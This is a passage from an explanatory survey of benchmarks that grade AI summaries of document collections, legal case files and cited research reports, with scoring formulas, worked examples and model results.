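The resulting answer key is only right if the documents match it. If a document lacks an insight it should contain, a summariser loses marks for not citing that document. If an insight appears in a document that shouldn't contain it, a correct citation of that document counts as an error. For the news articles, GPT-4o checked for both problems and rewrote the article up to five times. According to the researchers, the remaining discrepancies were mostly paraphrases and partial details. GPT-3.5 wrote each conversation one chapter at a time, with one insight per chapter, and the chapter was regenerated if GPT-4o didn't recognise the insight. The researchers inspected some of the output themselves,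 but models did most of the checking. When GPT-4o checks an article it wrote, it may overlook the same problem it overlooked while writing.

Finally, a model turns each subtopic into a question, such as "What do the students discuss regarding stress management?" This gives 92 questions. The summariser answers in bullet points and cites the numbers of the documents that contain each point. The prompt also specifies how many bullet points to write, one for each insight on the list. This keeps a model from gaining coverage by writing more bullet points, but it also reveals how many important points there are, which someone summarising real documents wouldn't know.

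### Coverage, citation and joint scores

For each insight *i* on the list, a judge looks for a bullet point that contains it. The mark *c*ᵢ is 100 if the bullet covers the insight fully, 50 if it does so partly, and 0 if no bullet covers it. With *n* insights:

Coverage = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

A program then compares the bullet's citations with the documents known to contain the insight. Precision is the share of the citations that are right, recall is the share of the right documents that the bullet cites, and *F*ᵢ is their F1. The citation score is the average of *F*ᵢ over the *m* insights that the summary covers at least partly, multiplied by 100:

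Citation = 100 × (sum of *F*ᵢ over the covered insights) / *m*

The joint score combines the two for each insight, with *F*ᵢ set to 0 if the summary doesn't cover it:

Joint = (*c*₁*F*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*F*ₙ) / *n*

The paper includes four summaries that answer the question about stress, which has five insights on the list. Claude 3 Opus wrote the one below, using documents chosen by a search program.

| Expected insight | *c* | Citations in the bullet | Documents with the insight | Correct citations | *F* |
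|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of deep breathing before bed | 50 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| The app Calm for 15 minutes each morning | 100 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.18 |
| A five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study | 100 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A 30-minute walk each afternoon | 100 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Three positive statements about oneself each day | 100 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.44 |

Coverage is 450 / 5, or 90. The *F* values add up to 1.66, so the citation score is 33. The joint score is (50 × 0.17 + 100 × 1.49) / 5, or 31.5, which the paper rounds to 32. These scores match the published ones if a repeated citation counts each time and the breathing tip counts as partly covered, presumably because the summary leaves out the ten minutes.

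The first two insights share a bullet point, so all five of the bullet's citations count for both. The two citations right after the breathing tip are wrong. The only correct citation for that tip is document 91, which the summary cites for the Calm app, so Claude gets some credit for the breathing tip by luck.

GPT-4o's summary for the same question was vaguer but much better cited, with a coverage of 70, a citation score of 64 and a joint score of 46. GPT-4o had an easier task because it received documents known to be relevant.

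### Comparing model grading with human grading

Grading a summary against the list takes a person about four minutes. Laban and colleagues had two of the researchers and two professional annotators grade the same 35 summaries. Their marks for 240 insights correlated at 0.77 on average. When two graders agreed that a summary covered an insight, they chose the same bullet point 95 percent of the time.

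The researchers then had two professionals grade 200 summaries, which took 13 hours and cost $325, and compared five models' grades with theirs. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.716 with the human grades and cost $6.90. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.751 for $15.10, while GPT-3.5 reached 0.495. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge for the main results. Its task is far easier than checking a claim against a whole novel, because the prompt contains only one insight and a few bullet points.

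However, GPT-4o's coverage scores averaged about six points above the human ones, and the difference ranged from one point for GPT-3.5's summaries to ten for GPT-4o's own. Laban and colleagues found no sign that judges favour their own model family, since Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overrated GPT-4o's summaries by about as much. Because the overrating varies by summariser, a difference of a few points in coverage between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

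### What the scores were in 2024

Laban and colleagues tested ten models, all now obsolete. In one setting, every model except GPT-3.5, whose context window was too small, received the whole collection. In the others, a search program ranked the documents by relevance to the question and gave the model the top-ranked 15,000 tokens, or about 15 documents. For comparison, they also tried a random selection and an ideal one, which used the answer key to pick the documents with the most relevant insights.

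Coverage ranged from 36.2 percent (GPT-3.5 with a random selection) to 81.4 percent (Claude 3 Opus with the ideal selection). The table gives results for four of the models and for people.

| Summariser | Coverage, all documents | Citation, all documents | Joint, all documents | Joint, best search program | Joint, ideal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 28.9 |
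| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| People | – | – | – | – | 56.1 |

Most models had joint scores of roughly 10 to 20 with the full collection. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, and the only one of the nine that did better with all the documents than with the best search program.

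The human score comes from two professional annotators who wrote ten summaries between them. They had up to two hours for each and saw only the ideal selection, because reading a full collection would have taken too long. Their score is therefore best compared with the last column, where the best model scored 44.6. People scored higher than the models because of their citations, which scored 73.9 against 64.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the models exceeded the human coverage score of 74.5.

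Laban and colleagues think the annotators would have scored higher than 56.1 with more time, and don't regard that score as an upper limit. It is also a rough estimate, since it covers only ten of the 92 questions. About a fifth of the annotators' citations were marked wrong. Some of these may be due to errors in the answer key, which could be checked by rereading the cited documents.

### Why a covered insight can have the wrong citations

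A model can state an insight after finding it in one document, but to get a full citation score it must cite every document that contains the insight. If an insight is in six of 100 documents, a random selection of 15 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of the six. A model given a random selection can therefore cover more than half of the insights, and most models did about that well. But a model can cite only the documents it received, which usually include just one or two of the six.

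This can't explain the low citation scores for the full collection, where the model had every document. Claude 3 Opus covered 76 percent of the insights, but only 31 percent of its citations were right, and it found 24 percent of the documents it should have cited. With the ideal selection, the two citation figures rose to 66 and 46 percent. The irrelevant documents probably make it harder to match a statement to the right document number, especially when all 100 documents are conversations about the same exam.

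A reader who wants to check a single statement needs only one correct citation, so low precision matters more to them than low recall. Recall matters if the reader wants to know how widely the documents support a statement, as in a review of clinical trials. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the documents that contain the statement, which nobody has for a research report based on the open web.

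Because the locations are known, the researchers could also test whether document order matters. GPT-4o's joint score was 24.1 with the relevant documents at the end of the prompt, 13.8 with them at the beginning and 11.4 with the documents in random order. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the relevant documents at the beginning.

### Later results

The most recent scores found for individual models are in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the same 92 questions but cut each collection to 20 documents, with each insight appearing in three of them. In a second condition, the model received two documents at a time over ten turns and updated its summary after each turn. The table gives joint scores.

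| Summariser | All 20 documents at once | Two documents per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| o3 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 24.9 |

These scores aren't comparable with those from 2024, because the collections are much smaller and each insight has fewer correct citations. In the table, the best model of early 2025 was only about seven points ahead of GPT-4o when both had all the documents. The second condition resembles incremental updating, and as in BooookScore, working in small steps made the summaries worse.

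Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, apparently on the same 627 instructions, including the 92 summary questions. It mainly measures how far scores drop when a model receives an instruction in pieces, so it is mostly evidence about conversations.

### Bullet points that match nothing on the list

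Coverage and citation scores don't penalise invented details. If Claude's summary had added that the Calm app cured a student's insomnia, the bullet would still cover the insight about the app and have the same citations, so all three scores would be unchanged. Laban and colleagues noticed invented insights in some low-scoring summaries but didn't count them.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, reused the documents to measure such additions. They gave five models two to ten documents and a subtopic, without saying how many bullet points to write. GPT-4o mini then checked whether each expected insight appeared in the bullet points and whether each bullet point matched an expected insight, and the worse of the two results counted. The "hallucination rate" is the share of bullet points that match no expected insight. If four of six bullet points match, the rate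 is 33 percent.

Average rates were between 20 and 45 percent for news and between 52 and 75 percent for conversations. For most models, the rates changed by no more than five points between two and ten documents. Partial matches counted as correct. A stricter rule would have made little difference for news but would have changed the results for conversations by up to 30 points.

Most of the unmatched bullet points were not fabricated. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullet points alongside the documents and sorted the errors into four overlapping types. The published counts are for news summaries of two documents. Of the 55 errors they found in GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, 62 percent were too generic or otherwise uninformative, 53 percent ignored the instructions (by straying from the subtopic, for example), and 22 percent distorted a detail, such as by presenting one person's opinion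 as a general fact. None were fabrications. Across all models, fabrications made up at most 9 percent of the errors. The hallucination rate is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness. The list is much shorter than the documents, so a true but irrelevant statement counts as a hallucination.

The researchers also asked for only those insights that at least two documents share. The summaries became shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by an average of 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Most of the errors in the news summaries they read were insights that appeared in only one document. Such an insight may be faithful to its source, but it misleads a reader who asked for corroborated information.

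In another test, Belem and colleagues asked models about subtopics that fit the theme but that none of the documents discussed. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79 percent of the time and GPT-4o up to 44 percent. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining up to 71 percent of the time. Models generally declined less often when they had more documents. The original scores can't measure this ability, because a subtopic with no insights has nothing to cover or cite.

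### Artificial documents and separate insights

The answer key treats insights as separate, but some of them overlap, as real information often does. In the news collection about the shoe retailer Foot Locker, one insight is that the company wants about 40 percent of its revenue to come from brands other than Nike by 2026, and another is that it expects to double its revenue from those brands. Belem and colleagues found that models tended to combine overlapping insights into a single bullet point, which lowered their coverage, though a reader might well prefer the combined version.

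The list also equates importance with repetition, since every insight on it appears in several documents. In a court file or a set of company records, the most important fact may appear only once, like the burned ledger in the ferry novel. A summariser that looks only for recurring statements could do well on this benchmark but miss such a fact.

The documents are simpler than real ones in other ways too. A model wrote each one independently, so none refers to another or corrects an earlier one, and the insights don't contradict each other. A summariser never has to decide which of two conflicting documents to give more weight, as it would with the migraine trials. Laban and colleagues suggest adding disagreements, such as having some students like a study technique and others dislike it. The answer key would then have to specify how a good summary should describe the disagreement, which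 is harder than listing the documents that mention it.

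## Gavel: checklists and a searching judge for legal case files

Court files are messier than the collections in Summary of a Haystack because later documents answer, amend and overrule earlier ones. But some American lawsuits already have trusted summaries, written by lawyers and law students for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website about large civil rights cases. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A writer reads the docket (the court's chronological list of filings), picks about eight documents that cover the main events, and summarises the case using a checklist of facts. A more experienced colleague then reviews the summary. Writing a summary usually takes one to four hours, but an unusually complex case can take ten or more.

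*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used these summaries to grade language models on the same task. The documents of a single case often exceed 100,000 tokens. One tool, Gavel-Ref, compares a model's summary with the expert's. Another, Gavel-Agent, is meant for cases without an expert summary and searches the documents instead.

### How Gavel-Ref scores a summary

Both tools use a checklist of 26 items, including the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought, court rulings and settlement terms. It comes from Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, and took experts more than ten hours to design. Gavel-Ref works in five steps:

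1. A model goes through each summary and lists every value it finds for each item, with the supporting text.
2. A judge compares the two lists. If an item has a single value, the judge gives 1 point for the same information, 0.5 if one version contains the other, and 0 if they differ. If it has several, the judge matches them one by one.
3. A program pools the values from all items and computes precision, recall and F1. The F1 is the checklist score *C*.
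4. A model extracts facts from any text that the checklist didn't cover, called residual facts. The judge matches these in the same way, which gives a second F1, *F*.
5. The judge rates how similar the two summaries are in reading level, narrative order, sentence structure, formatting and citation style, each from 1 to 5. The average, rescaled to 0–100, is the style score *W*.

The total is:

Score = *α* [(1 − *r*) *C* + *r* *F*] + (1 − *α*) *W*

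Here *r* is the share of the expert's summary that lies outside the checklist, which averages 11 percent. The weight *α* is 0.9, so style counts for a tenth of the score.

In one *Multi-LexSum* case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, sued Ford over an apprenticeship test that put Black applicants at a disadvantage. For this case, the table compares three items from the expert's summary with those from an invented model summary.

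| Item | Expert's summary | Model's summary | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 27 December 2004 | 27 December 2004 | 1 |
| Remedies sought | Injunction; damages; back pay | Injunction; damages | 2 |
| Settlement terms | $8.55 million; a new selection process; a psychologist to design it; 279 people added to the eligibility list | $8.55 million; a public apology | 1 |

Four of the model's five values match, so precision is 0.80. The expert's summary has eight values, so recall is 0.50, and *C* is 61.5. Suppose that each summary also has four residual facts, one of them shared (*F* = 25), that *r* is 0.1, and that the style ratings average 4 (*W* = 75, if a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 100). The total is then:

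0.9 × (0.9 × 61.5 + 0.1 × 25) + 0.1 × 75 = 59.6

The invented apology is a serious error in a legal summary, but deleting it would raise the total by only about four points.

Listing values separately allows partial credit. Ruan and colleagues checked only whether one summary's entry for an item contained the other's, so the model here would have received no recall credit for naming two of three remedies. Dou and colleagues found that 76 percent of checklist items have more than one value.

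The checklist also depends on fine legal distinctions. Settlements and court decrees are separate items, and an agreement that a court enters as an order counts as a decree. The court approved Ford's agreement, so a model might list its terms as a decree for one summary and as a settlement for the other. None of the terms would then match, even if the summaries agreed completely.

### Results for 12 models

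Dou and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025, most of which now have successors. They used 100 cases, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. To limit memorisation, they chose mostly cases filed in 2025. The prompt included the checklist of items to cover. The table shows precision and recall for checklist values. The experts' summaries averaged 885 words.

| Model | Total | Precision | Recall | Residual facts | Style | Words |
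|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 7.3 | 71.0 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 9.4 | 69.5 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 | 71.0 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.9 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 10.5 | 71.0 | 586 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 17.3 | 68.3 | 712 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 16.7 | 59.1 | 943 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 49.5 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 5.0 | 65.5 | 391 |
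| Qwen3 32B | 48.8 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 6.3 | 66.2 | 371 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.6 | 66.1 | 43.4 | 4.8 | 66.6 | 324 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 45.8 | 69.3 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 62.2 | 293 |
| Gemma3 12B | 43.7 | 65.9 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 59.9 | 264 |
| Gemma3 27B | 42.9 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 3.5 | 59.9 | 270 |

Ten of the 12 had higher precision than recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit information more often than they invent it. Omissions were also common in the novel summaries in FABLES. The conclusion is probably right, but a true statement that matches nothing in the reference counts as an error, as in the tests by Belem and colleagues.

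In one case, about a Palestinian woman in immigration detention, the expert's summary ends on 1 July 2025, before the district judge had ruled on a recommendation to release her. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both report that he sent the matter back to the magistrate judge on 16 July. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same event on the same date, but Gavel-Ref gives no credit for it. So although a third of Gemini's values had no match, the share it invented is probably well below that.

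Settlements were especially hard. In an earlier version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average match was 0.97 for filing dates but between 0 and 0.12 for three settlement items. Few of the cases had settlements, though, so the settlement averages come from a handful of summaries.

Scores also fell as cases got longer. Between the shortest and longest cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 61.8 to 51.9, GPT-4.1 from 57.4 to 46.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 55.3 to 50.8. These three could take in up to a million tokens. The other models had smaller context windows, and the researchers cut the ends off documents to make the longest cases fit, so their scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5 was an exception to the decline, rising from 50.4 to 53.0.

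Much of the decline may be due to short summaries rather than poorer reading. The experts wrote 470 words on average about the shortest cases and 1,339 about the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went only from 405 to 560. The prompt had asked for summaries that weren't excessively long. Gemini's recall fell from 63.6 to 47.9, but its precision rose from 63.4 to 68.1. When models instead worked through the documents in chunks and filled in the checklist, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries, so the models could evidently find much of the missing information.

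### Facts outside the checklist

Residual facts appear in 78 percent of the expert summaries, 6.8 on average. A typical one is that the case is closed. These facts make up only about a tenth of the total score, and no model did well on them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored highest, partly because they included more. Over 90 percent of their summaries had more than eight residual facts, while the other models averaged fewer than four.

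Even with this addition, Gavel leaves some things ungraded. The checklist has an item for a court's rulings but none for its reasons, so a summary that explains a ruling wrongly may lose little credit. The checklist also doesn't rank items by importance. Because the program pools all values, an item with ten minor filings affects the score more than an item with only the sum of money that ended the case.

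### What 160 hours of annotation tested

To test how well models perform the grading steps, Dou and colleagues had people do the same work. Four American undergraduates listed the checklist values in 40 long expert summaries. Annotators also judged 150 pairs of checklist entries and rated the style of 25 pairs of summaries, and one annotator extracted 281 residual facts. The work took 160 hours and cost about $3,000. The free models GPT-oss and Qwen3 matched these annotations about as well as GPT-5 did.

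The annotators spent about an hour per summary correcting lists that GPT-5 had drafted, and they may have missed some of the same values it did. As with the model-proposed errors in StorySumm, this makes GPT-5 and similar models look more accurate. On the ten longest summaries, three annotators' lists matched each other with an average score of 83.6, but starting from the same draft would raise that score too. Agreement was moderate on whether two individual values were equivalent (a kappa of 0.57) and low on style (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32).

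A more basic limit is that the annotators never read the case documents, so their work can show whether a model correctly extracts and compares the contents of summaries, but not whether those summaries are accurate or complete.

### Gavel-Agent searches the documents

Gavel-Agent fills in the checklist from the documents, so that a summary could then be compared with it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the wider family of such graders, which gather evidence themselves because the text they receive may not contain what they need for a verdict. Gavel-Agent gives a model six tools:

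- list the documents, with their types and lengths
- read up to 10,000 tokens of one document
- search one or all documents for a text pattern, such as "Filed:"
- look at the checklist so far
- add values to it
- replace values in it

The model chooses one action at a time. To keep the prompt short, the program keeps the full results of only the last five actions and reduces up to 95 earlier ones to a brief note. The model must give a quotation and its location with every value, so a person can check it quickly. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) adapts a related method to help people check summaries of sworn testimony, using short facts called nuggets.

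The agent may stop only when every item is complete or marked "Not Applicable". To mark an item "Not Applicable", it needs a passage that rules the item out; finding nothing is not enough. However, the agent itself judges whether an item is complete, and it can do so without having opened every document.

Dou and colleagues compared the agent with two methods that read the entire case file. In one, GPT-4.1 received the whole file at once, with a separate prompt for each of the 26 items. In the other, a smaller model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, read the file in chunks of 16,000 tokens and updated the checklist after each. The agent used the same small model and did best when the work was split among 26 separate agents, one per item. The 40 cases had 1,040 items to fill. The annotators' lists had values for 651 and none for the other 389.

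| Method | Average match | Left empty, of 651 | Filled in, of 389 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 49 | 107 |
| Gavel-Agent, Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.36 | 39 | 102 |
| Chunk by chunk, Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.35 | 15 | 188 |

The chunk method missed the fewest items but filled in nearly half of those that should apparently have stayed empty. Wrong values tended to survive later updates. Some of the additions are correct, though, because the annotators' lists came from the expert summaries, which can leave things out. For example, each of the three methods filled in the type of lawyer in nine cases where the list had none. Every plaintiff either has a lawyer or appears without one, and both count as values for this item, so the experts most likely hadn't mentioned it.

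In a lawsuit over Idaho's abortion law, the agent reported that each side would pay its own legal fees. The researchers' display marks this claim as a hallucination because the expert's summary lists no settlement terms. But that summary also mentions an agreement to dismiss the case, and such agreements often include a clause about fees, so someone would have to read the document to know whether the agent was wrong.

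The agent used 36 to 54 percent fewer tokens than the other two methods. This saving depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. According to the earlier version of the paper, the whole-file method used 4.4 million tokens, apparently per case, and the agent 2.8 million. Most of the 4.4 million must come from sending the same file 26 times, at about 170,000 tokens each. A single prompt for all 26 items would take about a sixteenth of the agent's tokens. Dou and colleagues preferred separate prompts because they were more accurate, but a single prompt remains an option for anyone who can accept some loss of accuracy.

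### When the search misses a document

Suppose the agent never opens Ford's settlement agreement and leaves the settlement terms empty. Its checklist then has only four values for the three items: the filing date and the three remedies. A summary with all eight correct values gets a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, because its four settlement terms match nothing in the checklist. A summary that leaves out the settlement terms but includes the other four values gets a perfect score. An incomplete checklist therefore gives a summary with the same gap a higher score than a complete one.

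This is a realistic risk. In the 12 cases where the annotators' lists included settlement terms, the agent left that item empty seven times, and the two other methods did so five times. One cause may be the agent's instructions, which give dismissal "with prejudice" (the plaintiff can't sue again) as an example of evidence that there was no settlement. Parties who settle often end the lawsuit with that kind of dismissal. Another cause may be that the agent must not reread text, so it can't go back for a value it failed to record.

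However, an empty item doesn't prove the search failed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 34 claims that a fact-checking system had wrongly left undecided, and in 33 of them the complete evidence had already reached the judge. Giving Gavel-Agent the settlement agreement directly would show whether it had trouble finding the terms or recognising them.

A different stopping rule might help if the search is at fault. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a small separate model scores whether the evidence so far is sufficient, and the search continues until the score passes a threshold or the agent reaches a step limit. Reading a few unnecessary documents seems to do little harm. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) hid the right source among two to ten irrelevant ones, a judge's recall fell by 2 to 5 points.

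Complete court files would probably be harder to search than these, because they may contain hundreds of routine filings. The Clearinghouse's writers had already picked out the documents that matter.

### From lawsuits to medicine

Dou and colleagues say that using the agent in another field only requires a new checklist. They tested this on ten Cochrane reviews with a checklist of 29 items, such as the population studied, the direction of the benefit and the certainty of the evidence. The agent matched the reviews' plain-language summaries better than the other methods did and used at least 77 percent fewer tokens.

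Ten reviews are a small sample. A Cochrane review is also a single document with standard headings, whose authors have already reconciled the studies, so the agent only has to find their conclusion. Working from the separate trials would be harder, as would working from a patient's records, where a medication list from March may contradict one from June and both may be correct for their dates. Gavel-Agent has not been tried on patient records. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks facts in machine-written clinical text against a patient's electronic health record.

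## Research reports with citations: grading a synthesis of many documents

Gavel starts from a fixed case file, whereas a deep research agent picks its own documents. In such a system, a language model searches the web and writes a long report with citations. Two agents given the same question may share no sources, and no grader has read everything they could have used. The grader must judge whether the agent found the right pages, as well as check whether the cited pages support its claims.

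### Published surveys as answer keys

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSynth-Eval*, removed the search step by giving every model the same documents. They started from published survey papers, which review the research on a topic. A model turned each survey's title and abstract into a request for a report, and the papers in the survey's bibliography became the sources. For many tasks, the sources total more than a million words. A model also extracted a checklist of facts from each survey. Six computer scientists then reviewed and edited the results and kept 96 of the 322 tasks, mostly about computer science.

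A task has about 200 checklist items. About 128 cover general content, such as the methods and datasets that a report on the topic should mention, and the other 72 or so cover organisation. Authors can group the same papers in several valid ways, so the request includes some of the survey's own choices as instructions. For example, one request names three categories into which the model must sort methods for efficient reasoning, and the checklist covers which methods belong in each.

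A judge gives each item 1 point if the report mentions it correctly, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong. The items form groups, and each group has a threshold *θ* at which a report gets full marks. If the points in a group add up to *S*, then:

group score = min(1, *S* / *θ*)

Suppose a group lists ten methods and has a threshold of eight. A report that describes eight correctly and omits the other two scores 1. If it instead describes those two incorrectly, *S* is 6 and the score drops to 0.75. The overall score is a weighted average of the groups.

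Zhang and colleagues tested four models from 2025 with two methods. In the first, the model received a summary of each paper and wrote the report in a single pass. In the second, it planned the sections, chose papers to read in full for each section, wrote the sections one by one and then polished the whole report. The table shows the results in percent. Precision is presumably the share of mentioned items that were correct.

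| Model | Overall, one pass | Overall, in stages | Organisation, one pass | Organisation, in stages | Precision, one pass | Precision, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 26.2 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 35.5 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 79.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 79.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 69.5 | 90.1 |

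Precision is high and the overall scores are low, so the reports lost most of their marks through omissions. Writing in stages raised every model's overall score. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that this approach helps models follow instructions about organisation, but the table supports that only for the two Qwen models. GPT-5.2's organisation score fell by ten points, partly because, when polishing, it often wrote that a section was unchanged from the draft instead of reproducing it. On the 59 tasks without this problem, the model scored 37.0 overall, but still only 28.4 for organisation.

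The researchers also tried commercial research agents on 39 of the tasks, giving each agent a list of permitted web addresses taken from the bibliography. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 28.7 overall, and Doubao scored 26.4. The agents' reports often cited only some of the permitted papers. When an agent fetches its own sources, the checklist score doesn't show whether an item is missing because the agent never opened the paper or because it read the paper and left the item out.

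### One survey as the standard

To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues had it grade the surveys themselves, which scored 96.1 percent. This is good evidence that the judge recognises correct content, at least in the wording the checklist came from. The test doesn't show whether the judge notices errors, because a judge that marked every item correct would have given the surveys 100 percent.

A survey may not be a fair standard for other reports. The instructions about organisation address part of this problem, and the thresholds let a report omit some items without losing marks. But the 128 general items still depend on what one group of authors considered worth including. Another expert could lose marks for leaving out a dataset that few people use now, and would earn nothing extra for spending three pages on a method that the survey mentions once.

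Scoring a second expert survey on the same topic against the first survey's checklist would show how much this matters. If the second survey scored 90, a model's 37 would mean that the model had missed a great deal, but if it scored 50, much of what the model "missed" would be a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

The judge also receives only the report and the checklist, not the papers, so if the survey misreports a paper and the model reports it correctly, the model can lose a point. The judge doesn't look for invented claims about anything outside the checklist.

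### Citation faithfulness and claim groundedness

Most people who ask for a report have no survey to compare it with, but they do have its citations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use these to calculate two scores. A model splits the report into claims and notes which web pages each one cites. A program fetches the pages, a small model summarises them, and a judge decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or contain too little evidence. Then:

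citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

An uncited claim can't count as supported because the judge has no page to check it against. It lowers groundedness even if it is true, but doesn't affect citation faithfulness.

Suppose a report on the invented migraine drug makes 20 claims. Twelve have citations, and the cited pages support 11 of those. Citation faithfulness is 11/12, or 92 percent, but groundedness is 11/20, or 55 percent. The table compares this report with three revisions.

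| Version | Claims | Cited | Supported | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 11 | 92 | 55 |
| Keeps only the three safest citations | 20 | 3 | 3 | 100 | 15 |
| Adds a citation to every other claim, two of them good | 20 | 20 | 13 | 65 | 65 |
| Deletes the uncited claims | 12 | 12 | 11 | 92 | 92 |

The first revision gets a perfect score for citation faithfulness, although a reader can check less of it than of the original. The second has more supported claims than the original but a much lower citation faithfulness score. The third scores high on both measures but may have lost eight true and useful statements.

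Real reports show the same gap. On one set of research questions, the version of OpenAI's Deep Research based on the 2025 model o4-mini scored 63.6 percent for citation faithfulness and 28.8 percent for groundedness. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored 71.7 and 56.4 percent. Dividing groundedness by citation faithfulness gives the share of claims with a citation, which was roughly 45 percent for OpenAI's agent and 79 percent for Perplexity's.

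Counting every uncited claim against a report may be too strict, since a conclusion can follow from cited claims earlier in the same paragraph. For research reports, *Thomson* (2026) adds a step called claim propagation, which credits some claims that have no citation of their own, so that a report doesn't have to keep repeating the same citation.

Another reason the judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* can be too strict is that it reads a summary of each page. If the summary leaves out the number that a claim depends on, a correct citation looks unsupported. The researchers had people check the judge that grades coverage, but describe no such check for this one.

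The researchers mainly studied how agents revise reports. When asked to add one missing point, the agents usually did so, but on average they also damaged or removed 31 percent of the required content already in the draft. When the researchers asked only for reflection and revision, 68 percent of Sonar's new reports had no citations. A grader who has approved a draft therefore has to check the whole report again after even a small change.

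### Missing trials and misleading selections

Suppose an agent finds the three small migraine trials that slightly favour the drug but misses the larger trials D and E. Its report describes the methods and results of the three trials in 20 claims, all cited and supported, and concludes that patients on the drug tend to have fewer migraine days. Both scores are 100 percent. The combined results of all five trials point the other way, but the judge checks only the pages the report cites, so it never reads D or E.

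The scores would be the same if the agent had found all five trials but left out the two unfavourable ones. Reporting those two couldn't raise either score, and one badly worded claim about them would lower both.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports a small study in which a model that runs on a laptop wrote a brief on the topic of each of 63 machine-learning papers. The right sources for each brief were the ones that paper cited, 18 on average. The model received either those sources or whatever a search program found in a collection of 1,062 documents. When it saw 1,500 characters of each source, 58 percent of its cited claims were supported in both conditions, but it cited 60 percent of the right papers when it was given them and only 40 percent when it relied on search. With 400 characters per source, more of its cited claims were supported when it used the search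 results (45 percent) than when it was given the right papers (37 percent). Automatic checkers did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a second checker confirmed that longer excerpts helped.

Measuring such omissions on the open web would take a list of the right documents, like the one in *Summary of a Haystack*.

Citation scores don't measure truth either. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the citation score of one benchmark, partly because a claim supported by its cited page may still be false, and the page may not be authoritative. In a checking prompt from *CompareDR* (2026), the judge decides separately whether the original citation supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The judge must not use additional sources to make up for a bad citation, or treat a page it couldn't obtain as a contradiction. This separates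 faithfulness from truth, but still only for claims that the report makes.

### Coverage measured with Wikipedia

To detect what a report omits, a grader needs a list that doesn't come from the report. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, build one from Wikipedia:

1. A program starts from one article and follows its links for up to three steps. A model chooses which links to keep, 50 from the first article and at most five from each later one.
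2. The model selects ten of the first 50 links, with everything that branches off them, as the scope of one task.
3. It writes a broad research request that fits this scope without listing its contents.
4. Each remaining link becomes a checklist item, which asks whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

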